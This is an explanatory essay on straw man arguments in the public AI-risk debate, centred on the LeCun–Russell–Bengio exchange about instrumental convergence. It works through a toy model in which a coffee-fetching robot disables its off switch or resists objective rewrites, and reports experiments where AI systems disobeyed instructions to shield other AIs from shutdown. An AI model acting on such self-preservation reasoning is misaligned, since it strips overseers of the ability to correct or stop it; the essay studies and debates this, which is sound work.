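# Straw man arguments in the public dispute over AI risk

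## The positions in dispute and the test for a straw man

Two loose groups disagree publicly about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Risk advocates argue that advanced AI poses a serious existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Skeptics argue that this risk is very small, that nobody has defined it properly, or that it gets too much attention. People in both groups complain that their opponents attack straw men. A straw man, in the ordinary sense, is a distorted and weaker version of what someone said, which a critic refutes as if it were the original. Only some of these complaints are right, and judging them requires a fair account of what people on each side believe and a test that applies equally to both sides.

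### What the two sides hold

Risk advocates warn of several different dangers. In 2023, AI scientists and other well-known people signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, on the importance of reducing the risk of extinction from AI. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites other warnings alongside it. In an interview for his 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned of cyber attacks, engineered pandemics and the loss of control over beings more intelligent than humans. Others write of "gradual disempowerment", in which humanity slowly loses control of politics, the economy and culture.

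The reasoning also varies. AI Impacts, a research group, has listed ten arguments for existential risk from AI, with counterarguments to each. One is that people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, select them for competence, and fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare, so that the systems end up directing the future. Another is that AI may speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and put them within reach of more people, which could happen even if AI systems do what they are told. A third is that humans with far more power than they have now might choose a future that most others would consider catastrophic. AI Impacts names different supporters for different arguments, though some people are listed for more than one, and it cautions that several of the ten describe the same route to disaster using different concepts.

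Many participants express their view as a p(doom), their subjective probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a range from 0% for Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, through about 50% for Hinton and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, two long-standing risk advocates. The paper calls these figures guesstimates and takes them from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI. The figures are hard to compare because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and there is no standard method for estimating its probability.

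"Skeptic" is an equally loose label. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) uses "AI risk skepticism" for doubt about the ways artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with human-level ability across the board) might cause a catastrophe, or for the belief that such risks are unfounded. In public debate the word covers more than that. Some skeptics think catastrophe is unlikely even if AI becomes very capable, for instance because power takes many forms and greater competence may not overcome all of them. Some think advanced AI is far off and the worry premature. Others expect safeguards to be enough, because people already keep in check companies that are more competent than any individual, and could likewise track which AI systems deserve trust and make the systems compete for users. Still others care most about the harm AI does now, and may have no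 opinion about the probability of extinction.

The differences matter because evidence against one of these views can leave another unaffected. A sudden leap in AI capability would weaken the view that advanced AI is far off. It would not weaken the view that safeguards will work, and it might strengthen the case for worrying about present harms.

### Four kinds of distortion

Philosophers of argument have found the ordinary definition of the straw man too narrow. Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, proposed a second form. Ribeiro (2008), in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?*, distinguishes misrepresenting how strong a particular argument is from misrepresenting the state of the whole debate by picking a relatively weak opponent. Aikin and Casey (2014), in *Don’t Feed The Trolls*, add a form in which the critic invents the opposing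 position, and a counterpart in which someone makes an argument stronger than it was. The AI exchanges that follow are invented, to keep the forms separate from any real dispute.

In the plain straw man, the critic changes the claim. For example, a skeptic says that today's language models will not lead to human-level AI. A risk advocate answers that it is absurd to call AI useless when so many people use it, though the skeptic had not called it useless.

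A critic who attacks a weak man may quote the other side accurately, but is wrong to treat one of its weak arguments as its whole case. One of the ten arguments on the AI Impacts list is that AI will have very large effects, and that large effects generally raise the chance of large risks. AI Impacts itself gives the good reply that electricity production also has large effects, yet nobody regards electricity producers as an existential threat. If a skeptic makes this reply and then declares that the case for AI risk has collapsed, the other nine arguments remain unanswered.

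A hollow man is an opposing view that nobody holds. For example, a skeptic might say, "Some people want to ban the pocket calculator," and call for an end to the hysteria. Aikin and Casey regard phrases like "some say" as the usual sign of a hollow man, since they hide who is supposed to hold the view. Such a phrase isn't proof by itself, because the speaker may have real people in mind and be too polite to name them.

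An iron man is the opposite of a straw man: it replaces someone's claim with one that is easier to defend. Aikin and Casey give the example of a 2012 television interview in which Leslie Stahl asked the Republican congressman Eric Cantor how his party's opposition to tax rises fitted with Ronald Reagan's record of raising taxes. Cantor denied that Reagan had raised them. A blogger then defended Cantor by pointing out how far income tax rates had fallen under Reagan, and accused Stahl of dishonesty. This was a better claim than Cantor's, but Stahl had not challenged it. In the AI dispute, a risk advocate might say that AI will certainly kill everyone within five years, and a critic might attack the certainty and the date. If a sympathiser then protests that the advocate only meant that the danger deserves precautions, the improved claim makes the critic appear to have attacked a straw man.

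Strengthening an opponent's argument is often good because it tests a view against its best rival. The same idea is behind Rapoport's rules, a code of debate in which critics are asked to restate a position well before attacking it. In *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, Aikin and Casey (2016) object when the improved version is taken for what the speaker said, or when it uses up time on an argument that was never going to be relevant. They conclude that open-mindedness is a virtue only within limits.

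They also accept the other three forms when the context is harmless. A music teacher who tells a pupil that their playing sounds like a tortured cat is exaggerating to help. They say a straw man of any form becomes a fallacy when someone uses it to end an argument too early and to make the opponent look unworthy of a serious answer. A skeptic may therefore begin with the weakest argument for AI risk, because many people repeat it, and go on to better ones without doing anything wrong.

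### What a straw man is not

The most exact account of the plain straw man comes from Walton, in *The straw man fallacy*, who takes it over from the logicians Johnson and Blair. Call the critic M and the target N. Three conditions must hold:

- M attributes position Q to N.
- N's position is in fact a different one, R.
- M criticises Q as though N held it.

No condition depends on what M intended. Stevens (2021), in *Fooling the Victim*, accordingly allows that a straw man can arise from negligence or innocent misunderstanding. An honest critic deserves less blame and will normally withdraw after seeing the original words, but honesty does not affect whether R has been answered. A misunderstanding that nobody uses to refute anyone, such as a garbled summary in an otherwise neutral article, does not meet the last condition and is simply an error.

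Attributing a motive to a speaker is a separate fault from the straw man. A skeptic may say that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, and a risk advocate may say that a skeptic has money in the industry. Either remark could be true and could give listeners a reason to check the speaker's facts, but neither addresses the speaker's claim. The same is true of less insulting explanations. Field's survey found that the experts least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Unfamiliarity may help explain why experts disagree, but pointing it out does not answer an expert who argues that safeguards will hold. Concern may also partly explain familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Motive attribution becomes a straw man when the critic uses the motive to replace the stated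 view. Walton discusses an example in which someone dismisses a speaker's words on the ground that the speaker, as a communist, cannot mean them.

Refuting a claim that someone really made is also not a straw man, however extreme the claim. Field reports that Yampolskiy puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, so a critic who argues that this is far too high is answering a claim Yampolskiy made.

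### The test in five steps

These distinctions yield a test, which applies in the same way to a risk advocate and to a skeptic:

1. Quote the target's own words, with enough context to show any qualifications.
2. State what the critic attributed to the target.
3. Ask whether the target is committed to that claim.
4. Ask whether the rebuttal still works against the claim that the target did make.
5. Ask whether the critic says that one person stands refuted, or a whole side.

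The quotation must come first because readers cannot identify a straw man from the critic's text alone. In *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, Oswald and Lewiński (2014) describe the fallacy as a misrepresentation of someone else's discourse, by misquotation, selective quotation, loss of context or the invention of an opponent. The test does not depend on whether such distortions persuade an audience, which is a matter for experiments.

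Walton explains "committed" using the logician Charles Hamblin's idea of a commitment set, a list of the propositions that a person has taken on through assertions and other moves in a discussion. The list includes only public commitments, not private beliefs. A critic can paraphrase the target and still stay within the set. For example, if someone has said that having a child means a lot of financial charges, "parents are under economic pressure" is a fair paraphrase, but "having a child means financial ruin" is not.

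Paraphrases often mishandle qualifications. Walton notes that critics tend to turn a claim that allows exceptions into one that allows none, and that they may treat an analogy as if it asserted a perfect match. One argument on the AI Impacts list compares AI to a second intelligent species: humans dominate other animals through superior cognitive and coordinating abilities, so a more able "species" would dominate humans. A critic who objects that software is not a biological species has mistaken a comparison for an identity, while one who objects that humans owe their dominance more to shared culture than to individual brainpower has engaged with the argument.

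If the target is present, Walton lets them say what their position is now, but their earlier statements remain binding as evidence of what it was. If the target is absent, judges should rely only on the record and give the target the benefit of the doubt when it can be read in more than one way. If the record is too thin to decide, the verdict has to be conditional.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is a good first example because one of his objections to the risk advocates fails the test and another passes it. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks his argument down into explicit and implied premises. The wording is the paper's, so any verdict depends on how faithful the reconstruction is. One premise is that arguments for existential risk contradict themselves because they require an AI that can destroy the world but is so limited that a bug in its code, or blind obedience to a rule, would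 make it go wrong.

The reconstruction names no opponent, so it is fair to compare it with a standard statement of the argument. AI Impacts writes that humans "won't figure out how to make systems" whose goals fit human welfare, and that AI systems will be "highly competent". It lists Christiano, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among those who have discussed this argument favourably. Bostrom did so as early as 2014.

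*The attribution.* Risk advocates supposedly believe in a machine that is extremely capable and stupidly limited at the same time.

*Commitment.* They are committed to the machine having the capability. The limitation they are committed to is that the human developers fail to give the system the goals they wanted. Andreessen's objection attributes this failure to the machine instead. His objection does apply to anyone who seriously offers one of the popular stories in which a machine carries out an order to the letter because it cannot grasp what people meant. The statement by AI Impacts contains no such story.

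When the rebuttal is applied to the real claim, the contradiction disappears, because a burglar can be very good at burglary and have no interest in the householder's welfare. A related objection might be stronger. One reader, commenting on the AI Impacts list, argues that AI models already have a sophisticated understanding of human motives, because they learn about the world from human writing and then work as assistants to humans. That bears directly on whether developers will fail. A risk advocate would reply that understanding what people want is different from wanting it too, and the two would then have a real disagreement.

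Andreessen's conclusion applies to a whole side of the dispute rather than one person, since it covers all arguments that uncontrollable, superintelligent AI will destroy humanity. The AI Impacts list includes two other ways people could lose control. They may hand most decisions to AI systems that decide better than they do, or events may start to move too fast for them to make choices. Neither involves a bug or a blindly followed rule. So the objection, as reconstructed, is plainly a straw man of the argument about competent agents, and it wouldn't support such a broad conclusion even if it were sound.

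Andreessen's other main objection is that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation and not science. Apart from the word "religious", this addresses a limitation that people who write about the risk acknowledge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* concedes that estimates of existential risk rely heavily on theoretical arguments, expert judgment and reasoning about events that have never occurred. The objection is therefore not a straw man. It may still be a poor objection, because some premises can be tested even without a standard method for estimating the final probability. For example, developers can test on existing systems whether they can give a system the goals they intend.

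### Divided camps

The most difficult question is whether a criticism is aimed at one person or a whole side, because people on each side disagree among themselves. Augustus De Morgan, a nineteenth-century logician whom Walton quotes, described a trick in which a critic takes one premise from some members of a party and another from other members, then attributes the resulting conclusion to the whole party, when perhaps every member would deny it. Skeptics are an easy target for this. Some say that AI is too weak to threaten anyone. Others say that it will be enormously powerful but that safeguards will keep it under control. A hostile critic can combine these views and claim that skeptics believe a weak machine will transform the world, although no skeptic believes this.

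Lewiński (2013), in *Polylogical fallacies*, describes a related error, the collateral straw man. In his invented example, candidates in Egypt's 2012 presidential election are arguing. Shafiq, from the old regime, accuses the secular revolutionary Sabahy of contradicting himself about an Islamic order, but it was Morsi, the Islamist, who had demanded one. Shafiq reports the demand accurately but attributes it to the wrong candidate. Someone who worries about AI-assisted pandemics is in Sabahy's position when told that machines have no desire to dominate. That reply may be a decent answer to a different risk advocate.

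A fair reply to one member becomes a weak man in much the same way when the critic offers it as a reply to the whole camp. A critic who establishes that humanity has at least a 10% chance of avoiding catastrophe has refuted Yampolskiy's 99%, but not Hinton's figure of about 50%. Similarly, a risk advocate who establishes that the danger is greater than zero has refuted LeCun's estimate, but not the position of a skeptic who puts it at 1% and thinks other problems are more pressing. The closer an estimate is to certainty, the easier it is to refute and the less anyone learns about the rest of the camp from the refutation. AI Impacts reports that the median members of several expert groups frequently give figures of around 0.4% to 5%, so they already reject both extremes. News stories and debates that present one prominent person's view as the view of a side, a habit known as spokesperson framing,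 make it very easy to mistake a reply to one member for a reply to the camp.

The economist Bryan Caplan, quoted in the forum post *what are the limits of the weak man*, offers a scale of how many adherents hold a foolish position, from none, through some and many, to most. The scale is useful, but it has no obvious point at which it becomes fair to charge the whole group with the position, and it measures only how common the position is. A widespread argument can still be weak, and refuting it helps the people who believed it but leaves the best argument for the same conclusion unanswered. A critic who wants to refute a side therefore has to show that the target is typical of that side and also answer the strongest argument on offer. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that Field's survey found two polarised groups of experts, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as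 an uncontrollable agent. This finding gives critics some idea of which views are typical, but doesn't identify the strongest argument in either group.

### When the charge is an evasion

Žagar (2021), in *Four Critical Essays on Argumentation*, observes that every summary leaves something out, that authors often call a critical review a distortion, and that an accusation of misrepresentation can be a "handy rhetorical technique" for people who dislike an argument. An omission is therefore not enough to prove a straw man. The accuser should be able to point to the missing words and explain why the rebuttal fails once they are restored.

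Scott Alexander's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) popularised the term "motte-and-bailey" for one such evasion, and credits the term to the philosopher Nicholas Shackel. Someone makes a bold claim, retreats to an obvious one when challenged, and returns to the bold claim once the critic has gone. (The bailey was the pleasant land around a medieval castle, and the motte was its ugly but defensible tower.) For example, some people who predict a technological "singularity" mean a specific explosion of machine intelligence, but under pressure say they mean only that technology will become unimaginably different. Alexander points out that this is the mirror image of the weak man, in which a critic replaces a strong position with a weak one to attack it. Because the person using a motte-and-bailey replaces a weak position with a strong one to defend it, each side can accuse the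 other indefinitely.

Both sides of the AI dispute can retreat from a bold claim to a mild one. A risk advocate can say that AI will kill everyone and later insist they said only that the risk is above zero. A skeptic can call existential risk science fiction and later insist they asked only for more attention to present harms. If the person made the bold claim and has not withdrawn it, a critic who attacks it is not attacking a straw man. Someone who openly gives up the bold claim is not retreating in Alexander's sense. Nor is anyone retreating when one member of a camp made the bold claim and another made the mild one.

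In other cases, the record cannot settle the dispute because the speaker never had a precise position. Lewiński (2020), in *Metalinguistic disagreements, underdetermination and the straw man fallacy*, imagines a candidate for a university post who claims to have written "a number of books", though an interviewer can find only one with the candidate as single or first author. The candidate protests that this twists his words, because he was also counting books with colleagues, one awaiting publication, and a manuscript about to go out for evaluation. Lewiński thinks it a mistake to look for what the candidate really meant by "book", because the word is loose, each party favours the meaning that helps their case, and sorting out the meaning is a legitimate part of the argument. "Doom" is at least as loose. When a critic takes it to mean extinction and the speaker protests that it included permanent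 disempowerment, perhaps neither has misbehaved.

In such cases, Alexander advises dropping the disputed word and stating the substance instead. A risk advocate could say, for example, that there is a 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction before 2100. A critic can quote that sentence and argue with it, and both will notice if either changes the subject.

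## Close reading: how skeptics have restated the case for AI risk

Skeptics such as the psychologist Steven Pinker have long objected that risk advocates project human ambition onto machines. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this objection in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a short article on Scientific American's blog network. When LeCun posted it on Facebook, Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied that the danger did not depend on ambition. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, then pressed the two sides to answer each other. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces their comments. The exchange suits the test well because everyone was present and could object to a bad paraphrase.

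### What Zador and LeCun rebutted

Zador and LeCun argue that intelligence doesn't bring with it an urge to dominate. They say people tend to assume the two go together because intelligence helped our ancestors to dominate others and to reproduce. They define intelligence as only the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, which doesn't supply the goal itself. Animals, they argue, got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI systems never went through. They add that orangutans are intelligent but largely solitary, that female Asian elephants cooperate without clear hierarchies, and that dominance-seeking seems to go with testosterone more than with intelligence. They conclude that artificial intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it, and that worry about the Terminator distracts from more likely harms.

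The Scientific American article takes its examples of dangerous AI from fiction: HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet, the defence system in *The Terminator*. It says people seem to worry most about "power-hungry robots deciding, of their own volition, to take over the world", but it names no researcher who expects this.

Russell was defending a different claim, instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Another commenter, Elliot Olds, gave LeCun the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. Olds argued that "unless we do something special to counteract this", the AI will resist shutdown because it would interfere with making money, and will seek power because that would help. Olds also complained that LeCun had never addressed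 the point.

Risk advocates still answer the evolutionary objection this way. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a web page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a robot that must cross a street to fetch coffee. The robot won't walk in front of a truck, because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were smashed, so it behaves as if it feared death even though it doesn't.

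Under the test, Zador and LeCun attribute to the worried public a belief that machines will have a will to dominate. Russell's argument does not require that belief. It even relies on one of their premises, that intelligence supplies means and not goals. Russell rejects their step from "no survival instinct" to "no self-preservation", because a machine may preserve itself as a means to some other goal. The facts about orangutans and testosterone have no bearing on that step.

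Many people do picture Skynet, so the article addresses a real view and is a useful correction for those who hold it. But the authors also conclude that people are unlikely to end up under the control of machines unwittingly. Here the article becomes a weak man, because that conclusion would require an answer to Russell as well. LeCun cannot have overlooked Russell's argument, because in the thread he quoted an earlier *Vanity Fair* piece in which Russell said that people had explained it to LeCun "in very simple terms".

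### The coffee example in numbers

Russell's version of the argument is a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions, moves between situations with known probabilities and collects rewards. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Here the only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A human may switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that, however small the chance of interference, "the agent will necessarily press that button".

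In a slightly more general version, success is worth 1 and failure 0. There is a 5% chance that someone will switch the robot off before it arrives, and disabling the switch reduces the robot's payoff by *c*, which may stand for time, energy or the risk of retaliation.

- If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95.
- If it disables the switch, it is certain to succeed and gets 1 − *c*.

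The robot disables the switch only if 1 − *c* is greater than 0.95, so the cost *c* must be below 0.05. If *c* is 0.02, the robot disables the switch, because 0.98 is greater than 0.95. If *c* is 0.10, it leaves the switch alone. Russell's button has no cost, so in his model any chance of interference above zero is enough for the robot to disable the switch.

This example proves that a machine without emotions or instincts can have a sufficient reason to stop people from switching it off, which refutes the inference from "no instinct" to "no self-preservation". It doesn't prove that disabling the switch will be easy in practice, or that developers will build machines that maximise this kind of reward. In the *Vanity Fair* piece, Russell said that a machine would kill anyone who threatened it on the way to the coffee, because "any risk to the coffee has to be countered". His mathematics doesn't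 support a claim that strong, since the robot tolerates the risk when *c* is 0.10.

Zador's objection amounts to saying that *c* is large, because killing humans is dangerous for a robot. They may retaliate or build "protector robots" to stop it. Russell answered sarcastically that 2 + 2 would not be 4 if one of the 2s were a 3, meaning that Zador had changed the model. Russell was right about that, but it was fair of Zador to ask whether the model resembles the real world. Zador then weakened his case by suggesting that an all-powerful robot could put a forcefield around its off switch. That is a less dangerous way for the robot to disable the switch, and Russell pointed out that he wanted to avoid that outcome too.

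LeCun observed that the robot's interest in survival ends once it has delivered the coffee. This is also true in the model, since no reward remains to protect. But his reply depends on the job having an end. Suppose the robot has to deliver 100 cups, each worth 1, and the 5% chance of shutdown comes before the first. The robot then stands to lose five cups on average, so it will give up any reward up to 5 to prevent shutdown, a hundred times as much as for a single cup.

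### Safeguards and the remaining disagreement

LeCun's main reply was that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, and rather incompetent not to provide a way of adding new terms later. He added that if these safeguards failed, people could still attack the machine physically or build a second machine specialised in neutralising it. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but nobody builds cars that way.

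A safeguard term changes the result. If the designers subtract 10 from the robot's reward for tampering with the switch or harming anyone, tampering yields less than −9, compared with 0.95 for leaving the switch alone. So LeCun answered Russell's actual argument by rejecting its assumption about the objective, and this part of his reply passes the test.

Richard Mallah, another participant, summarised the response from Russell's side, which was that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that there is commercial pressure to release systems before they are safe enough. In the example, the designers have penalised tampering and harm. But if nobody thought to penalise locking doors, and locking the door to the room with the switch lowers the robot's score by 0.01, it will lock the door and score 0.99. The penalty also has to be large enough relative to the reward.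 If the coffee were worth 1,000, a penalty of 10 would hardly matter.

LeCun would say that the designers can then add a rule about doors. But changing the robot's objective may be as likely to keep it from fetching the coffee as shutting it down. If there is a 5% chance that someone will rewrite the objective so that the robot no longer fetches anything, the arithmetic is the same as before, and the robot has a reason to prevent the rewrite. Updates therefore work reliably only on a machine that has no incentive to resist them.

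Russell's own remedy was to stop building machines with a fixed and fully known objective. Consider a robot that is unsure whether its owner wants the coffee, and believes that the owner will reach for the switch only when carrying on would do damage worth −10. Leaving the switch alone still gives 0.95. Disabling it gives 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) − *c*, or 0.45 − *c*. This robot leaves the switch alone even when *c* is zero, because it treats the owner's reaching for the switch as evidence that carrying on would do damage. Bengio liked this approach. Russell's remedy also means that he was claiming only that dangerous behaviour is a likely result of what he called the standard model of AI, not that it is inevitable.

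The end of the thread was about as close as it came to an accurate restatement. LeCun thought the participants agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives, and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system with enough power to threaten humanity and a bad objective that was somehow impossible to modify. Bengio saw the disagreement in much the same way, as a question of whether people can handle misaligned values. Perhaps, he said, LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% probability of success while Russell was not. Zador agreed with much of this summary. LeCun corrected it on two points, saying that societies already use law to set objectives for superhuman entities such as corporations, and that his defensive machines would resemble police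 with jurisdiction over AI only.

Both sides used Facebook as evidence. LeCun mentioned that the company had stopped maximising clicks when the side effects became clear. Russell took this as evidence that clever people had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system, while LeCun thought it showed that they could correct it. They needed to settle whether people would also correct a much more capable system in time. Bengio addressed this in his last comment, saying that as agents become more powerful, misalignment does more harm and leaves less time to react.

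Russell and LeCun also misdescribed each other. Russell paraphrased LeCun as thinking that only "extremely stupid" people would give a very powerful machine a bad objective, and wrote "QED" after the Facebook example. LeCun had said that it would be stupid to leave out safeguards and incompetent to leave out a means of correction, and Facebook had a means of correction. LeCun told Russell that he missed the point by arguing that "emotions of survival" would inevitably lead to danger, but Russell had just written that the behaviour had nothing to do with such emotions. Both are plain straw men, although neither man based his whole case on one.

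A better defence of LeCun appeared a month later in a forum post, *Fetch The Coffee!*, which contrasts two robots. One is little more than a vacuum cleaner with a cup holder, and its programmers have settled every detail in advance. It might injure someone with hot coffee, but it won't take over the world. The other can carry out requests that nobody trained it for. To fetch coffee, it has to work out whose coffee to fetch, how much to bring, and that a photograph of a cup won't do. The post suggests that a machine that gets all this right from general principles might well work out from the same principles that killing someone would defeat the purpose of the errand. General intelligence would then bring some safeguards with it. One commenter objected that such a robot's real goal would be some imperfect proxy for satisfying requests. It could fetch coffee perfectly well while creating, out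 of sight in the basement, a new race of beings whose requests are easier to satisfy. Russell's MDP cannot settle this disagreement, because it includes neither language nor understanding.

Alex Turner, who was working on a mathematical theory of instrumental convergence in 2019, later criticised the debate as confused on both sides. He often agreed with Russell and Bengio, but he also thought that Zador and LeCun had raised a good question by asking why an objective that people choose must reward seeking power. He thought the participants should have been debating how likely it was, given an environment and their beliefs about the objectives a machine might have, that seeking power would be the best policy, or that training would produce it. Russell had described an objective that a machine could better achieve by disabling its off switch, and LeCun had pointed out that people can write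 objectives for which this isn't true. Neither showed how common each kind of objective would be among the systems that developers were likely to build.

### Machines without goals

LeCun and Bengio took opposite sides in the 2023 Munk debate. They argued again on Facebook that October, after LeCun asked experts who don't believe in extinction threats from AI to speak up (The Peak, *The Godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is*). By February 2026, each had an AI design to defend.

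LeCun presented his proposal at a workshop in Montreal on 5 February. According to *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026), an attendee's notes, he wants machines that predict the consequences of their actions and choose the actions with the lowest cost. Engineers would build constraints into the cost to rule out unsafe actions. He argued that some prompt can always get round a language model's safety training, but that nothing can circumvent these constraints. The design develops his 2019 reply about safeguard terms into an engineering proposal.

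Bengio calls his design Scientist AI. Bengio (2025) explained in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the laws of physics yield predictions without any preference about what happens, and that he hopes to train an AI predictor that is equally indifferent. Bengio and LeCun both spoke at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi later in February. Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that Bengio proposed systems that understand and predict the world "without having goals or intentions", though this summary is machine-written and so a weak source for exact wording. According to Digital Watch's summary of LeCun's session, *Fireside Conversation* (2026), he expected machines to surpass human intelligence gradually, over decades, and described current language models as mainly sophisticated systems for retrieving information.

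An obvious objection to Bengio's Delhi proposal is that a machine without goals cannot do the work that people want from AI agents. The objection is a straw man if the critic thinks that Bengio wants to abolish goals in AI altogether, because he had disowned that position before the summit. When someone in Montreal asked him whether removing agency would limit a system's capability, he replied that the predictor was a building block on which people could construct agents. But listeners could easily have thought that predictors without goals were the whole plan. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and produces a podcast, Bengio admitted that his communication "could have been better", because he had focused so much on them.

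Bengio's fuller plan includes a safeguard like LeCun's. To turn the predictor into an agent, one asks it how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then acts on the answers. Bengio warned the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that neural networks always make some mistakes, and that if the part that chooses actions is much smarter than the part that checks them, it may find exactly the cases the checker gets wrong. His remedy is a predictor that also estimates how far to trust its own answers and rejects questions on which it is unreliable. The same danger is a problem for LeCun's claim that nothing can circumvent his constraints, because a constraint against harm can only be as good as the machine's estimate of what is harmful. The two men now disagree about how well a safeguard holds up when a strong optimiser is working against it, which engineers can test.

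Bengio has also given a reason to expect self-preservation in AI systems that Zador and LeCun did not consider in 2019. Language models learn by imitating human writing, and he believes they inherit our drive to survive from it. He pointed Wiblin to experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He thinks instrumental convergence explains this poorly, because it isn't clear what a system gains by protecting another. Wiblin was surprised by this emphasis and would have worried more about companies deliberately training proactive agents with explicit goals. Bengio said he worried about both.

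If Bengio is right, the argument from evolution is incomplete, because although natural selection never acted on language models, it did act on the people whose writing they imitate. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) carries the subheading that tales of AI with a will to survive "say more about us than they do about language models". Bengio would reply that the models have learned from us. A skeptic who now argues against a human-like survival drive in machines is therefore answering a view held by a leading risk advocate, although Russell's argument does not depend on such a drive.

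### The claim of a corporate plot

Some skeptics pay more attention to who profits from a warning than to what it claims. This response became common in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10%.

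The hype version holds that such warnings are advertising. According to the introduction to Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, insiders who warn that their products could wipe out humanity "mean that their own work is maximally important" and needs unprecedented investment. The word "mean" makes this a straw man. Coxon said that the companies were endangering everyone's lives, and the critic replaces this with a boast about the product, but refuting the boast would show nothing about the danger. The man in Walton's example made the same move when he replaced a communist's words with what a communist must mean.

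The related claim that talk of extinction helps AI companies raise money or win customers can be tested. One could compare companies whose leaders issue warnings with companies whose leaders don't, or look at investment before and after a prominent warning. The results might embarrass the companies, but they would not change the probability of a catastrophe.

The version about regulatory capture is more useful because it concerns what companies will do with the law. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites the precedent of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and did not approve a new trunk carrier in 40 years. A critic can read a proposed AI rule and ask whether it exempts the companies that promote it, what it would cost a small competitor, and who would choose the regulators. None of this requires denying the risk, just as one can believe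 that an airline regulator favours incumbents and also that aeroplanes sometimes crash. Noah (2026) takes roughly this approach in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*. He thinks President Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but he doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. He is not trying to refute the risk advocates, so his argument is not a straw man of theirs.

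In Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), Matthew Petti argues that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. He makes no claim about motives, so his argument could be true even if everyone involved is sincere. One could check it by counting the developers able to compete at the frontier and tracking how much they publish about their models.

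The science writer Philip Ball holds a related view that is harder to classify. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. The claim about predictions is testable, and a poor record would be a good reason to discount their estimates. Three weeks later, in the *Prospect* article *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he added that the AI industry has set the terms of debate by cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose technology is beyond ordinary comprehension. He writes that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves", so he does not accuse them of lying.

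Ball quotes Coxon and Hubinger correctly, so he does not distort their claim. But he also writes that the real counter-argument is about the framing and not about "the numbers or probabilities". This attributes a motive, though it does not accuse anyone of bad faith. His own history also weakens his case, since he notes that Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking were giving such warnings years ago, and neither was selling AI. It is hard to see how the industry could have imposed the story, though it may have amplified it.

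In October, Scott Alexander replied to the whole family of accusations in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He lists three versions, which are hype, distraction from near-term harms and regulatory capture, and calls all of them "clearly false". He introduces them with "some say" and "others say", but this is not a hollow man, because writers such as Seymour had published at least the hype version.

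Part of Alexander's evidence is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. He also points to Bengio and Hinton, and to people who left AI companies at financial risk, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who stood to lose about $2 million in equity when he quit OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. Alexander slightly overstates his case when he says Hinton had no affiliation with a major AI company, since Hinton worked at Google until 2023, but someone who resigns to give a warning is unlikely to be doing it to sell AI.

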